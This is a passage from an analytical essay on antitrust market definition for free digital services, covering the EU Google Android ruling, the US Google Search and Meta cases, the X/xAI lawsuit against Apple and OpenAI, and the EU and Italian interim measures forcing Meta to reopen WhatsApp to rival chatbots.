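On the first objection, the judges accepted the Commission's distinction between whether Google *could* get away with a worse Android and whether it would want to. To the second, the Commission replied that a fixed standard of degradation would make the test useless in practice. The judges held that a precise quantitative standard "cannot be a prerequisite" and that the Commission may rely on a body of evidence without ranking the different kinds. Because companies compete on quality and innovation as well as price, the hypothetical drop in quality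 was relevant evidence for a product that hardly lends itself to a price test. *Competition in digital ecosystems*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, notes that Google had apparently argued that quality decided which operating system consumers chose, which probably weakened its case.

The court also considered whether Android's openness protected its users, since in theory somebody could use the code to build a better version if Google let the system decline. But that would be expensive, and Google's agreements stopped any manufacturer that wanted the Play Store from selling phones that ran an unapproved fork. Google therefore still largely decided which versions reached the public, even though the code was free. Publishing a model's weights might likewise give up less control than it seems to, if businesses that want to use a modified copy also depend on something else the developer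 can withhold.

In September 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision, but annulled the part about revenue sharing across a range of devices and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and on 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal. Its press release, *Google Android* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), covers the effects of pre-installation, the restrictions on forks, Google's justifications and the size of the fine, but does not list market definition. The General Court's ruling on the quality test therefore stands, though without clear endorsement from the Court of Justice.

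### No agreed five per cent

Google's complaint about imprecision deserves more consideration than the court gave it. A price is a single number, but Android could get worse through late security updates, shorter battery life or heavier tracking, and the same phone owner might be furious about one and never notice another. There is no natural way to combine these changes into one measure, so nobody can say what a 5% worse Android would be like.

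This matters because the size of the change affects how broad the market looks. Hardly anyone abandons a product over a trivial decline, so almost any product would look like a market of its own. If the decline is severe enough, nearly everyone leaves and the market looks enormous. In a price case, the 5 to 10% convention prevents each side from picking the increase that suits it. In a quality case, the parties can argue about both the size and the kind of decline. For example, email would become a closer substitute for QQ if QQ no longer showed who was online, but users would more likely look for another messenger if QQ filled up with advertisements.

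Both courts replied, in effect, that the test is a way of thinking about substitution and can be useful without a calculation. This is a convincing reason to consider quality at all. Companies with free products plainly compete on quality, and a rule that ignored whatever can't be measured would put them beyond the reach of much of competition law. Wolters Kluwer similarly argues that the law should not be limited to what can be measured. Sometimes a rough judgment is good enough. Changing from Android to an iPhone means buying another phone and learning another system, and few people will do that over a modest decline in any aspect of quality.

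But without a numerical threshold, a company loses its best means of proving the authorities wrong. In a price case it can show, for example, that 12% of customers left when the critical loss was 8%. Google could show only that Apple was a competitor, which its internal documents did. The judges answered that the documents did not show how *strong* the competition was. They were right, but the Commission had not measured that either. It had reasons to think that few people would switch, but it had no threshold for how many would have been enough to prove it wrong.

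The lack of a threshold also makes it hard to apply the result of one case to another. The Chinese court treated 23 million additional MSN users as strong evidence that Tencent faced real competition, without working out how many would have been too few. The two outcomes probably differ largely because of the products, since a second messenger is free and can run beside the first, while most people carry one phone. A chatbot is more like the messenger, and its users don't have to persuade their friends to move with them. Yet a chatbot built into a phone may benefit from the same inertia that kept people using Google's pre-installed apps. Because these considerations conflict, a judge needs to know roughly how many users would leave, and after how large a decline in quality.

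## Google Search and Meta: how American judges measured substitution between free services

American judges have had far more data than the Chinese and European courts on what people do when a free service gets worse or disappears. Two judges on the federal court in Washington used such data very differently. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, relying mostly on what search engines do and how the industry treats them. Judge James Boasberg found in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had no monopoly in social networking, mostly because of where people went when they lost an app or had a reason to use it less.

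### A search market without a price test

The Department of Justice and nearly every state sued Google in 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Google paid more than $26 billion under these contracts in 2021. The governments proposed a market for "general search services", engines such as Google and Bing that take any kind of query and search the whole web. Google argued for a much wider market for answers to queries, which would also include Amazon, Yelp, TikTok and Wikipedia.

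In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), none of the governments' economists ran a hypothetical monopolist test. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this understandable, since users pay nothing for search. He relied instead on the Brown Shoe factors, a list of practical signs of a market that the Supreme Court set out in a 1962 merger case. The factors are industry or public recognition, a product's peculiar characteristics and uses, unique production facilities, distinct customers, distinct prices, sensitivity to price changes, and specialised vendors. He left out those that concern price.

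On search engines' characteristics and uses, Mehta noted that about 80% of Google's queries have no commercial purpose, and that shopping and travel sites can't answer most of those. Nearly 12% are navigational, meaning the user types a site's name only to get to that site. Google's economist objected that nobody treats a search engine as a one-stop shop, since the median visit is one query and lasts 20 seconds. Mehta agreed that visits are short but thought this was beside the point, because people keep returning to the same engine with different questions.

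The industry also treated search engines as a separate product. Browsers let people change their default only to another general search engine. Google compared its quality mainly with Bing's, and as early as 2009 it tracked its market share only against other search engines. It later stopped, for reasons that never became clear at trial.

The factor about production facilities normally concerns whether other firms could quickly start making a product if its price rose. Mehta replaced the price rise with a drop in quality. He considered whether Amazon or Meta could turn its own service into something like a search engine if Google became substantially worse, and thought this would take extraordinary expense and a long time. He was in effect applying a quality test to suppliers, whereas the Chinese and European courts had applied one to users.

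Google had some evidence of substitution. In a 2020 Bank of America survey, 58% of respondents said they started online shopping searches on Amazon and 25% on Google. Mehta replied that shopping accounts for a minority of Google's queries, and that people can easily use both sites because queries are free. He regarded the two as complements that people use together. Depending on the subject, specialised sites got between 33% and 88% of their traffic from clicks on a search engine's results page. A Google study also found that people who took up apps such as Amazon or Spotify entered more queries on Google.

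That study is weaker evidence than it looks because it relies on a correlation. Someone furnishing a flat will probably use both Amazon and Google more that month, so use of the two can rise together even if each search on one replaces a search on the other. An experiment that took Amazon away from randomly chosen people could show whether they search more on Google as a result.

Google had 89.2% of all queries in the market that Mehta accepted, and 94.9% of those on mobile devices.

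### What Google would lose by getting worse

For about three months in 2020, Google ran something close to a quality test. It studied the effect of weakening large parts of its ranking system, enough to lower its results by one point on an internal quality scale. A Google executive testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower quality by about half a point. The decline in the study was about twice that, yet global search revenue fell by only 0.66 to 0.99%.

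Mehta used the study as direct evidence of monopoly power, not to define the market. He considered it alongside Google's admission that it does not consider whether users will go to a specific rival when it changes its search product, and reasoned that only a monopolist could be so unconcerned.

The study estimates only the revenue Google would lose by making search worse, and a full test also needs what Google would gain. A monopolist that raises its price collects the increase from everyone who stays, but one that lowers quality gains only what it saves on computing and engineers or earns from extra advertising. Google reported over $162 billion from search and related services in 2022, so a loss of 0.66 to 0.99% would be about $1.1 to $1.6 billion a year. Lowering quality would be profitable only if it saved or earned more than that. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how many users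 leave, because someone who gets a poor answer may search again and see more advertisements. The same executive also warned that a much larger decline in quality might drive away disproportionately many people. Still, the study estimated the effect of a defined drop in quality, which nobody had done for QQ or Android.

### Chatbots outside the market but inside the remedy

At the liability stage, Google argued that AI proved newcomers could still challenge it. Mehta was unconvinced, because AI had not replaced the traditional components of search and still depended on user data to find the most relevant pages. But he called generative AI perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search. Google had sped up the public trial of its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, and launched it one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing.

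Bing had only about 6% of searches, yet pressure from Microsoft led Google to release an AI product earlier than it had planned. Google still made the decision to deploy, but its monopoly in search did not stop a rival from influencing the timing.

Generative AI was virtually absent from the case when it began, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). It had become central by September 2025, when Mehta ruled on remedies. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* quotes his finding that Google was still dominant and that "no new competitor has entered the market", although generative AI products "may yet prove to be game changers". ChatGPT had been available for almost three years, so he evidently did not count it as a new competitor in general search.

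He still let chatbots shape the remedy. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains, he refused to order Google to sell its Chrome browser, or to sell Android if other measures failed, and instead banned exclusive distribution contracts. The ban covers the Gemini app as well as search. Google must also share some search data with rivals, potentially including OpenAI. Google may still pay to be the default if the deal is not exclusive. The final judgment, issued in December 2025, sets up a six-year framework.

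Leaving chatbots out of the market is consistent with including them in the remedy, because market shares describe current competition, while a remedy has to work for years. Mehta's reliance on Google's steady share is less convincing. A steady share shows that Bing has not gained on Google, but it is very little evidence of whether chatbots have. If half the questions that people used to ask Google moved to ChatGPT, Google's share of *search-engine* queries could stay at 90%, because those questions would also drop out of the total.

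The boundary became stranger in September 2026, when Mehta dismissed lawsuits by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media. *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) reports that he treated search and its AI features as one integrated product. An AI summary above Google's results is therefore part of search, but ChatGPT's answer to the same question apparently is not. Britain's competition authority drew a similar line when it designated Google in 2025.

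### Can AI keep Google in check?

Critics of the remedy think Mehta expected too much from AI. In August 2026, technology policy specialists Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali told the appeals court that generative AI can't constrain Google's search monopoly because the monopoly funded the AI, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) argues that Google is now using payments for default placement to dominate AI as it did search. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) also asks the court to ban these payments, which Mehta condemned in his first ruling but later allowed.

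At the remedies hearing, Google's lawyer said that if Google could not bid for default placement, Microsoft would simply buy an exclusive deal for Bing. He also said that companies were "competing just fine with Gemini" and called OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a "lark", according to Robertson in *US v. Google*. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues more broadly that AI disrupted Google's core business while the court was still considering remedies, and approves of Mehta's call for "humility". ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) also supports his refusal to break up the company, but finds inconsistencies in how he ended the unlawful agreements.

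ChatGPT's success is good evidence that a new kind of product can find an audience without default placement. It does not show that Google's search users would leave if search got worse, and the critics are right that some people who prefer a chatbot will choose Gemini and stay with Google. Stucke and Ezrachi (2025), in *Ecosystems, Antitrust Errors & the Numerator Bias*, argue more generally that narrow markets hide the power of a company that controls many connected products. They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating a company's size as proof of monopoly without considering what constrains it. This dispute lacks a count of how many people leave Google for a chatbot, and how many of them choose one from another company.

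Both sides have appealed. Machine Herald's *Google Files 111-Page DC Circuit Brief Challenging Search Monopoly Conviction* (2026) reports that Google's May 2026 brief contests both the monopoly finding and the order to share data. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by early August, and Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. The U.S. Department of Justice has posted papers from the case dated up to at least 21 October 2026.

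### The market the FTC drew around Facebook

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, alleging that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 to remove them as competitors. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning services people use to keep up with friends and family. It included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

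In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the FTC's market definition. He adapted the hypothetical monopolist test to free products by asking whether a firm that controlled Facebook and Instagram would maximise its profit by making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition. Nobody had measured this directly, so he used the question as a guide to other evidence.

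He also considered the Brown Shoe factors, which supported a wider market than the FTC's. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, largely from strangers and chosen by an algorithm, as on TikTok and YouTube.

The FTC argued that Meta had in effect raised its price by showing more ads. Judge Boasberg answered that the ads had become more relevant and that users hardly minded them. In a Facebook experiment, people who saw no ads spent just 7% more time on the platform, and fewer than 0.01% of users in Europe took up an ad-free subscription. These numbers could also support the FTC's case. If removing every ad makes so little difference, adding a few would drive hardly anyone away, and Facebook would look like a market of its own.

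### Five ways to lose an app

Meta estimated in 2021 that TikTok had cut Facebook use by 17 to 26% among people who had downloaded TikTok. It also tracked nearly 50,000 people's phones for eighteen weeks and found that time on its apps traded off most with time on YouTube, then TikTok. Boasberg gave more weight to five experiments, four of them caused by accidents or government orders, than to Meta's evidence from everyday use.

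| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment experiment | Meta's expert paid randomly chosen people $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, over four weeks | Use of the app fell by about two-thirds; YouTube gained the most time, then Meta's other app, then TikTok |
| Meta outage, October 2021 | Meta's apps went offline for several hours | TikTok gained most, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
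| India's TikTok ban, from 2020 | The expert compared India with a weighted average of other countries | After nine months, Facebook time was up over 60%, against no change elsewhere; Instagram time was up 150%, against about 25% |
| US TikTok shutdown, January 2025 | TikTok went offline for about half a day | Instagram use rose by 58 or 72% and Facebook use by 10 or 12%, depending on the data |
| YouTube outage, 2018 | YouTube went offline for 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose by 7% |

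The economist John List ran the payment experiment for Meta with 6,000 people, whose phone use he first tracked for four weeks without paying anyone to change it. A popular app can gain time without being a particular substitute for Instagram. If YouTube already takes up 10% of somebody's phone time, it may get 10% of any spare hour. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time. A ratio of 1 means that the app gained time only in proportion to its earlier use, and a higher ratio suggests that people chose it as a replacement.

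For people who cut back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. For those who cut back on Instagram, it was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. No other app stood out. Boasberg called this the best single piece of evidence of what people regard as alternatives to Meta's apps.

The FTC's market was hard to defend because it included Snapchat but left out TikTok, which gained more from Meta's users on nearly every measure. The FTC also had no substitution data of its own. The case for excluding YouTube was stronger, since List's ratios put it only slightly ahead of Snapchat, and Boasberg conceded that including it was debatable. With both TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta had around 30% of the time spent. Without YouTube, its share was 54% by the FTC's own expert's count, which was still too low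 for a monopoly. Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* suggests that measuring shares by time may help other defendants whose customers use several services at once.

### Minutes have to go somewhere

Boasberg accepted that none of these experiments was a SSNIP test. Outages and bans remove a product completely, and List's incentive of $4 an hour was large enough to remove most use. Such evidence can show which app users turn to next, but the test depends on how many would leave after a *small* worsening. Those who leave first are the least attached, and they may choose different alternatives from people who have lost the app altogether. To make up for this limitation, Boasberg pointed to the size of the shifts and to the roughly $4 billion Meta spent in 2024 on Reels, the short videos it had introduced to compete with TikTok.

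A deeper difficulty is that a day has a fixed length, so if people stop looking at Instagram in a queue, they will spend those minutes on something else, perhaps a game or a newspaper. List's ratio corrects for an app's general popularity, but not for the occasions on which people use it. Two apps that both suit a spare five minutes will gain time from each other even if one offers news of a cousin's baby and the other offers cooking videos, which are no substitute for that news.

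Boasberg's partial answer was that Reels was still new during the 2021 outage, so people were mostly missing posts from friends, yet they turned to TikTok and YouTube. But the outage lasted only hours, and people can wait that long for news from friends. India's TikTok ban lasted long enough to avoid that problem, but it tested switching in the opposite direction. Even if TikTok users found what they wanted on Instagram, that doesn't prove Facebook users could find what they wanted on TikTok.

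The two judges would probably have disagreed about each other's cases. Mehta gave little weight to the large number of people who used both Google and Amazon, while Boasberg saw the overlap between users of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube as a sign of a common market. Mehta expected a substitute to do everything a search engine does, whereas Boasberg required only that a rival could take a meaningful share of people's time. An assistant that only writes code would fall outside ChatGPT's market under Mehta's standard, no matter how many programmers preferred it. Google Search might fall inside that market under Boasberg's standard if enough people went there whenever ChatGPT was down.

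Boasberg's kind of evidence seems better to me when the experiment resembles the change that matters, because the results can prove either side wrong. When the experiment is much larger or shorter than that change, a judge also needs to ask, as Mehta did, what the product does, to tell whether people found a replacement or just passed the time.

### A monopoly in the past

The FTC also lost because of timing. It sued under a law that lets it stop only current or imminent violations, so it had to prove that Meta was a monopoly in 2025. Boasberg acknowledged that personal social networking may have been a separate market when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp, or even when the FTC sued. He did not mention TikTok when he ruled in 2021 and 2022 on whether to dismiss the case.

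Experiments from the 2020s provide almost no evidence about whether Facebook's users had good alternatives in 2012, and they may even obscure the harm. In List's experiment, the app with the highest diversion ratio for Facebook users was Instagram, which would be independent if Meta had not bought it. This finding suggests that Meta had acquired an unusually close substitute, though it does not prove that the purchase was illegal.

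The FTC also raised the cellophane fallacy, arguing that Meta's apps were already worse than they would be under competition. Boasberg replied that this would not change which substitutes users turned to first or exaggerate their response to an outage, and both points are good. He added that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopoly, which the FTC had not shown. This reply is weaker, because it comes close to requiring proof of monopoly before anyone may question the evidence against monopoly.

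### Taking ChatGPT away

Researchers could repeat these experiments with chatbots. During the TikTok shutdown, YouTube's analysts identified people who tried to open TikTok, found it offline and opened another app within five minutes. A researcher with access to a panel of volunteers' devices could use the same method during a ChatGPT outage, counting how many people opened Gemini, Claude or a search engine and how many waited. Counting those who waited matters because someone who asks ChatGPT the same question two hours later has not switched services. Dividing each service's count by its usual share, as List did, would keep Google Search from looking like a close substitute just because so many people use it.

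Time would be a poor measure for chatbots, though, because a good one may finish a task sooner than a bad one, whereas social media companies sell advertisements by the minute. It would be better to count completed tasks, or at least questions asked. An experiment could offer people money for each day they go without ChatGPT, preferably varying the amount to also show how they respond to a small cost.

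Italy has already provided one opportunity: OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the country's data-protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared Italian programmers with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Using the same kind of weighted comparison that List used for India, they also found a significant rise in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, which suggests that some Italians regained access to ChatGPT.

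That suggests the alternatives were poor, but it is old evidence about very different products. Google had not yet released Bard in the European Union, for example. The study also did not measure how many people moved to another chatbot, and no published study appears to have measured this for ChatGPT, either during the Italian ban or during an outage. The chatbot companies may well have the figures. Much of the evidence in the Meta case came from internal records of Meta, TikTok and YouTube that the lawsuit made public.

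## The iPhone and WhatsApp disputes: is there a market for AI chatbots?

A lawsuit in Texas may make some of those figures public. In August 2025 two of Elon Musk's companies, X (formerly Twitter) and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. Two months later Meta barred other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp, and competition authorities in Rome and Brussels intervened. Both disputes raise the question of what a chatbot competes with when most of its users pay nothing.

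### The market X and xAI claim

In June 2024 Apple and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be built into the iPhone's operating system, so that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could pass questions to it. X Corp. and xAI call this arrangement exclusive in their *Complaint* (2025). They argue that chatbots improve by learning from users' prompts, so prompts from hundreds of millions of iPhones give ChatGPT an advantage over its rivals. They also accuse Apple of ranking rival chatbots low in its App Store and of delaying Grok's updates. They say Apple acted out of fear of "super apps", which combine services such as messaging, payments and shopping and would make the choice of phone matter less.

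They propose a market for "generative AI chatbots", meaning AI systems that hold human-like conversations and create new content instead of following a script. It covers chatbots on websites, in phone apps and built into devices. They exclude image generators such as Midjourney and coding assistants because each does one kind of task, while a chatbot responds to any prompt. They exclude chatbots that serve a single industry, such as healthcare, for the same reason, and because these would need new data and retraining before they could compete. They also exclude scripted customer-service bots because these can't produce anything new, and search engines because these use different technology and can't do things like plan a trip, teach someone to code or offer emotional support.

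Judge Mehta reasoned similarly about Google, and his argument has the same weakness. Midjourney can't replace all of ChatGPT, but someone who uses ChatGPT only for programming could switch to a coding assistant without missing the rest. If enough of these users would leave when chatbots got worse, the market definition is too narrow, even if everyone else would stay. X and xAI give no figures for what people use chatbots for, so we can't tell from their complaint how large such groups are.

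The exclusion of search engines is the hardest to defend. The companies' examples are all things that search engines do badly, but the market's boundary depends on how many prompts a search engine could answer well enough. The difference in technology is also shrinking, since Google now puts AI answers above its search results.

X and xAI have some evidence from inside the industry. They cite an OpenAI strategy document that refers to an "AI chatbot space", and another in which OpenAI recognises that search engines lack some of a chatbot's features. Such documents can be good evidence because a company making plans has reason to be accurate about its rivals. X and xAI also quote ChatGPT describing itself as an AI chatbot, but this proves only that people use the term.

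They limit the market to the United States and propose a worldwide market as an alternative. One reason they give for the US limit is that chatbots work best in the languages that dominate their training data. This would better support a market of English speakers than a US market, because a chatbot trained mostly on English works as well in London as in Dallas.

Within this market, the companies describe a subset of customers who use chatbots on smartphones. They argue that a laptop is no substitute for these people because it can't go everywhere a phone goes. That is true, but someone unhappy with ChatGPT on an iPhone needs only another chatbot's app on the same phone. The companies do not list the subset as a separate market in their first legal claim. The subset mainly serves to make the iPhone deal look more important.

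Their own numbers give a rough limit on how much chatbot use the deal could close off. They put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65% and the mobile share of AI use at just over 60%. If iPhone owners use chatbots about as much as other people do, around 39% of American use takes place on iPhones. The deal covers only the part of that use that goes through Siri and other built-in features, and Grok can still compete for the rest through its own app.

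### The price rise in paragraph 139

The complaint's hypothetical monopolist test for chatbots is a single sentence in paragraph 139. X and xAI assert that a monopolist could impose a small but significant and lasting increase in the price of chatbots, and that too few customers would switch to non-generative AI tools or search engines to stop it. They give no figures. Paragraph 120 uses nearly the same wording for smartphones, where it makes sense because phones have prices. The companies add there that Apple raised the iPhone's price by nearly 20% in 2020 and that 89% of iPhone customers replace their phone with another iPhone.

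Most chatbot users pay nothing, so there is no price to increase. The sentence could be about subscribers only, but they are a small group. Subscribers can also switch to the free version of the same chatbot, a substitute the sentence leaves out. A subscriber who does this stays inside the claimed market, but the monopolist still loses the subscription. Plaintiffs suing Microsoft have avoided part of this difficulty by claiming a market for subscriptions alone.

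Paragraph 139 also considers too few alternatives. The ones X and xAI mention there do not include generative tools, so they leave out coding assistants and image generators, even though the companies had just argued that these were outside the market. The companies also do not consider people who would stop using AI for some tasks. A monopolist would lose money when users did this or switched to coding assistants and image generators.

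To support the claim, X and xAI would first have to replace the price rise with a specific change that free users would notice, such as a lower daily limit or advertisements between answers. The law allows a test based on quality in this way. They would then need to know how many prompts users would stop sending and what users would do instead. Only use that left chatbots altogether would count against X and xAI, because the hypothetical monopolist owns every chatbot. They would also need to know how much the monopolist would gain from lower computing costs or from advertising and new subscriptions.

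OpenAI probably holds the best evidence. If it has ever changed the free limits for some users and not for others, its records would show how their use changed, though data from users' devices or from competitors would be needed to show where they went instead. Its planning documents might also show whether it considers Google Search or only other chatbots when it sets those limits. Evidence from outages would help identify alternatives, with the same reservations as for Meta's outage evidence.

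Paragraph 139 may still be right. Egan and colleagues found that paying consumers mainly want to have AI at all, whoever provides it. If so, they would tolerate a lot from a monopolist who owned every chatbot, which supports the market X and xAI describe. But they would also readily leave ChatGPT for another chatbot, which weakens the claim that OpenAI has monopoly power within that market. These consumers are also very sensitive to price, so even the monopolist might lose too many of them by raising prices.

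### Is ChatGPT's share 80%?

X and xAI allege that OpenAI controls at least 80% of the market and cite sworn testimony by an OpenAI executive that ChatGPT's US share reached 85% in 2024. They also cite several other measures, which produce quite different figures.

| Measure | Figures in the complaint | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Use on the web, US | A share only | About 80% |
| Use on the web, phones only | A share only | Close to 90% |
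| App downloads, to July 2025 | 938 million, against 200 million for the next app | At most 82% |
| Spending on apps, to August 2025 | $2 billion, 30 times that of rival apps combined | About 97% |
| Monthly visits, 2025 | Over 5 billion, more than ten times "other leading" chatbots | Over 90%, or possibly much less |

The last three shares are calculated from the raw figures. ChatGPT has 82% of the combined downloads of the top two apps, so its share of all downloads can't be higher than that. If five rivals each had nearly 200 million downloads, ChatGPT's share would be about 48%. Downloads also include people who tried an app once and deleted it. The figure for visits is ambiguous, since the companies could mean that ChatGPT has ten times as many visits as all the leading rivals together or ten times as many as each of them. On the second reading, if there were five rivals with a tenth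 of ChatGPT's visits each, ChatGPT's share would be 67%.

Spending gives the highest share but counts only people who pay through an app, so it leaves out free users and makes a company that gives away more of its product look weaker. Website visits miss people who use a chatbot's app or reach it inside another product.

That gap matters most for Meta, whose assistant is built into WhatsApp. According to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*, Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users worldwide by late 2025. If the worldwide market contained only Meta AI and ChatGPT, ChatGPT would need four billion monthly users, about half of humanity, to have 80% of the total. X and xAI could fairly reply that many of Meta AI's users have done little more than type something into WhatsApp's search bar. That is a reason to count use instead of users, but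 it also means the 80% figure depends heavily on which is counted. Adding up users also double-counts anyone who uses both services.

Measuring share by time spent would give yet another result. If people ask ChatGPT eight questions for every two they ask a rival, ChatGPT has 80% of the questions. If the rival takes twice as long to answer each one, ChatGPT has only 67% of the time, and its share would fall further if ChatGPT became faster.

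The best measure depends on what someone wants to prove. X and xAI argue that a chatbot that receives more prompts gets better and attracts more users, but none of their figures counts prompts. Revenue would be more useful for judging whether OpenAI could raise its subscription price.

All these figures are also from 2025 or earlier. By 2026 the American Economic Liberties Project was writing about Gemini's "rapid rise". Egan and colleagues found that most subscribers leave a service within a year, so a share of spending measured in August 2025 is weak evidence of who will have market power at a trial in 2027. A steady share would be stronger evidence, but it might mean only that a company wins new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

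### From share to power

A share of 80% would usually be strong evidence of monopoly power in an American court, although Tencent's similar share did not persuade the Chinese judges. X and xAI also say that several barriers protect OpenAI: the feedback from prompts, the cost of computing power, the shortage of skilled researchers, ChatGPT's famous name and the Apple deal itself.

Grok is a poor example of the first barrier. X and xAI say that it has won praise for superior features but has never had more than a few per cent of the market. If so, a company can build an excellent chatbot without most users' prompts. Grok's small share could mean that people stick with ChatGPT out of habit, which would give OpenAI room to let quality slip. That would be a better argument for market power than the one about training data, but it needs evidence that Grok was better for what most people use chatbots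 for.

The companies also offer what they call direct evidence, OpenAI documents that they say show a plan to double the price of its Plus subscription over four years, or about 19% a year. They argue that OpenAI couldn't do this without power over prices throughout the market. But a plan to raise the price doesn't show that OpenAI could carry it out, and a subscription that does far more in four years might be worth twice as much even in a competitive market. The argument would be much stronger if OpenAI raised the price without improving the product and kept its subscribers.

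### Apple leaves and OpenAI goes to trial

Apple and OpenAI both maintained that their deal had never been exclusive (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). Apple said that X and xAI had not identified any agreement that stopped it from working with other chatbots, and argued that "choosing one partner first is not unlawful" (quoted in CTV News). It also said that iPhone owners could reach other chatbots through apps and browsers, and that X and Grok ranked high in its App Store. OpenAI accused Musk, who helped to found it and later left, of "a campaign of lawfare".

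These answers are mostly about what the deal did. If Grok is one tap away on the same phone, the deal may have closed off very little competition, even if chatbots are a market and OpenAI dominates it. But Mehta found that Google's default contracts broke the law although people could change their search engine in the settings. The deal's effect depends on how many people use the alternative.

In November 2025 Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the lawsuit. In a brief order, he warned against reading the decision as a judgment on the merits and left disputed facts for later. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations could support a claim if they were true, so the ruling does not establish that chatbots are a market or that paragraph 139 is correct.

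In a brief filed in February, OpenAI (2026) complained that xAI had not produced a single internal document on the merits, including anything about barriers to entry or about training data that Grok supposedly lost. OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence by using messaging apps that delete messages automatically. xAI's former finance chief, who now works for OpenAI, said in a sworn statement that his deleted exchanges with Musk covered, among other things, how Grok performed against its competitors. This is one side's account, but if it is right, some of the best evidence of whom xAI regarded as its competitors may be gone.

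On 14 September 2026, X and xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple on undisclosed terms and permanently dropped their claims against it (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI asked to see the agreement, but the court decided that it was not relevant to the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The claims against OpenAI are due to go before a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese financial news article that relays Reuters.

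So OpenAI will face trial without Apple, over an arrangement that also needed Apple's consent. The jury may have to decide whether chatbots form a market, but it will not decide whether Apple misused its control over what goes into an iPhone.

### Meta closes a door in WhatsApp

WhatsApp lets businesses connect their own systems to it through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline can use it to send messages about a flight, and AI companies used it to let people chat with an assistant inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. The ban applied immediately to new companies and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp, according to the AGCM, Italy's competition authority. Businesses could still use more specialised AI for tasks such as customer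 support.

The AGCM was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp and displaying it prominently. In November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms. In December the AGCM (2025) imposed interim measures that required Meta, while the investigation continued, to suspend the terms that could shut rivals out. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots had strained systems "not designed to support" them, according to LexisNexis.

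The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. On 4 March Meta let the other assistants back in for a fee. In May it offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which on 9 June 2026 ordered Meta to restore access within five working days on its pre-ban terms, which included free access. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) states that the order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision. Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) adds that it expires in June 2029 at the latest.

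The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said officials had learned from earlier waves of technology, when they acted too late for anyone to challenge the leading companies.

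Meta said it would appeal. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026 and in it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban, and that the fee gave rivals meaningful access. The Commission's main investigation continues and has no deadline. The Italian investigation was due to run until 31 December 2026, but the Commission has since extended its own case to cover Italy.

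### Two markets, and only one with a dominant firm

Each authority separated the market where Meta has power from the market where its conduct does harm. Neither had to show that any company dominates AI chatbots.

| Case | Where a company allegedly has power | Where competition allegedly suffers |
|---|---|---|
| X and xAI | US smartphones (Apple); generative AI chatbots in the US or worldwide (OpenAI) | The same markets |
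| AGCM | Consumer communications apps (Meta) | AI chatbot services |
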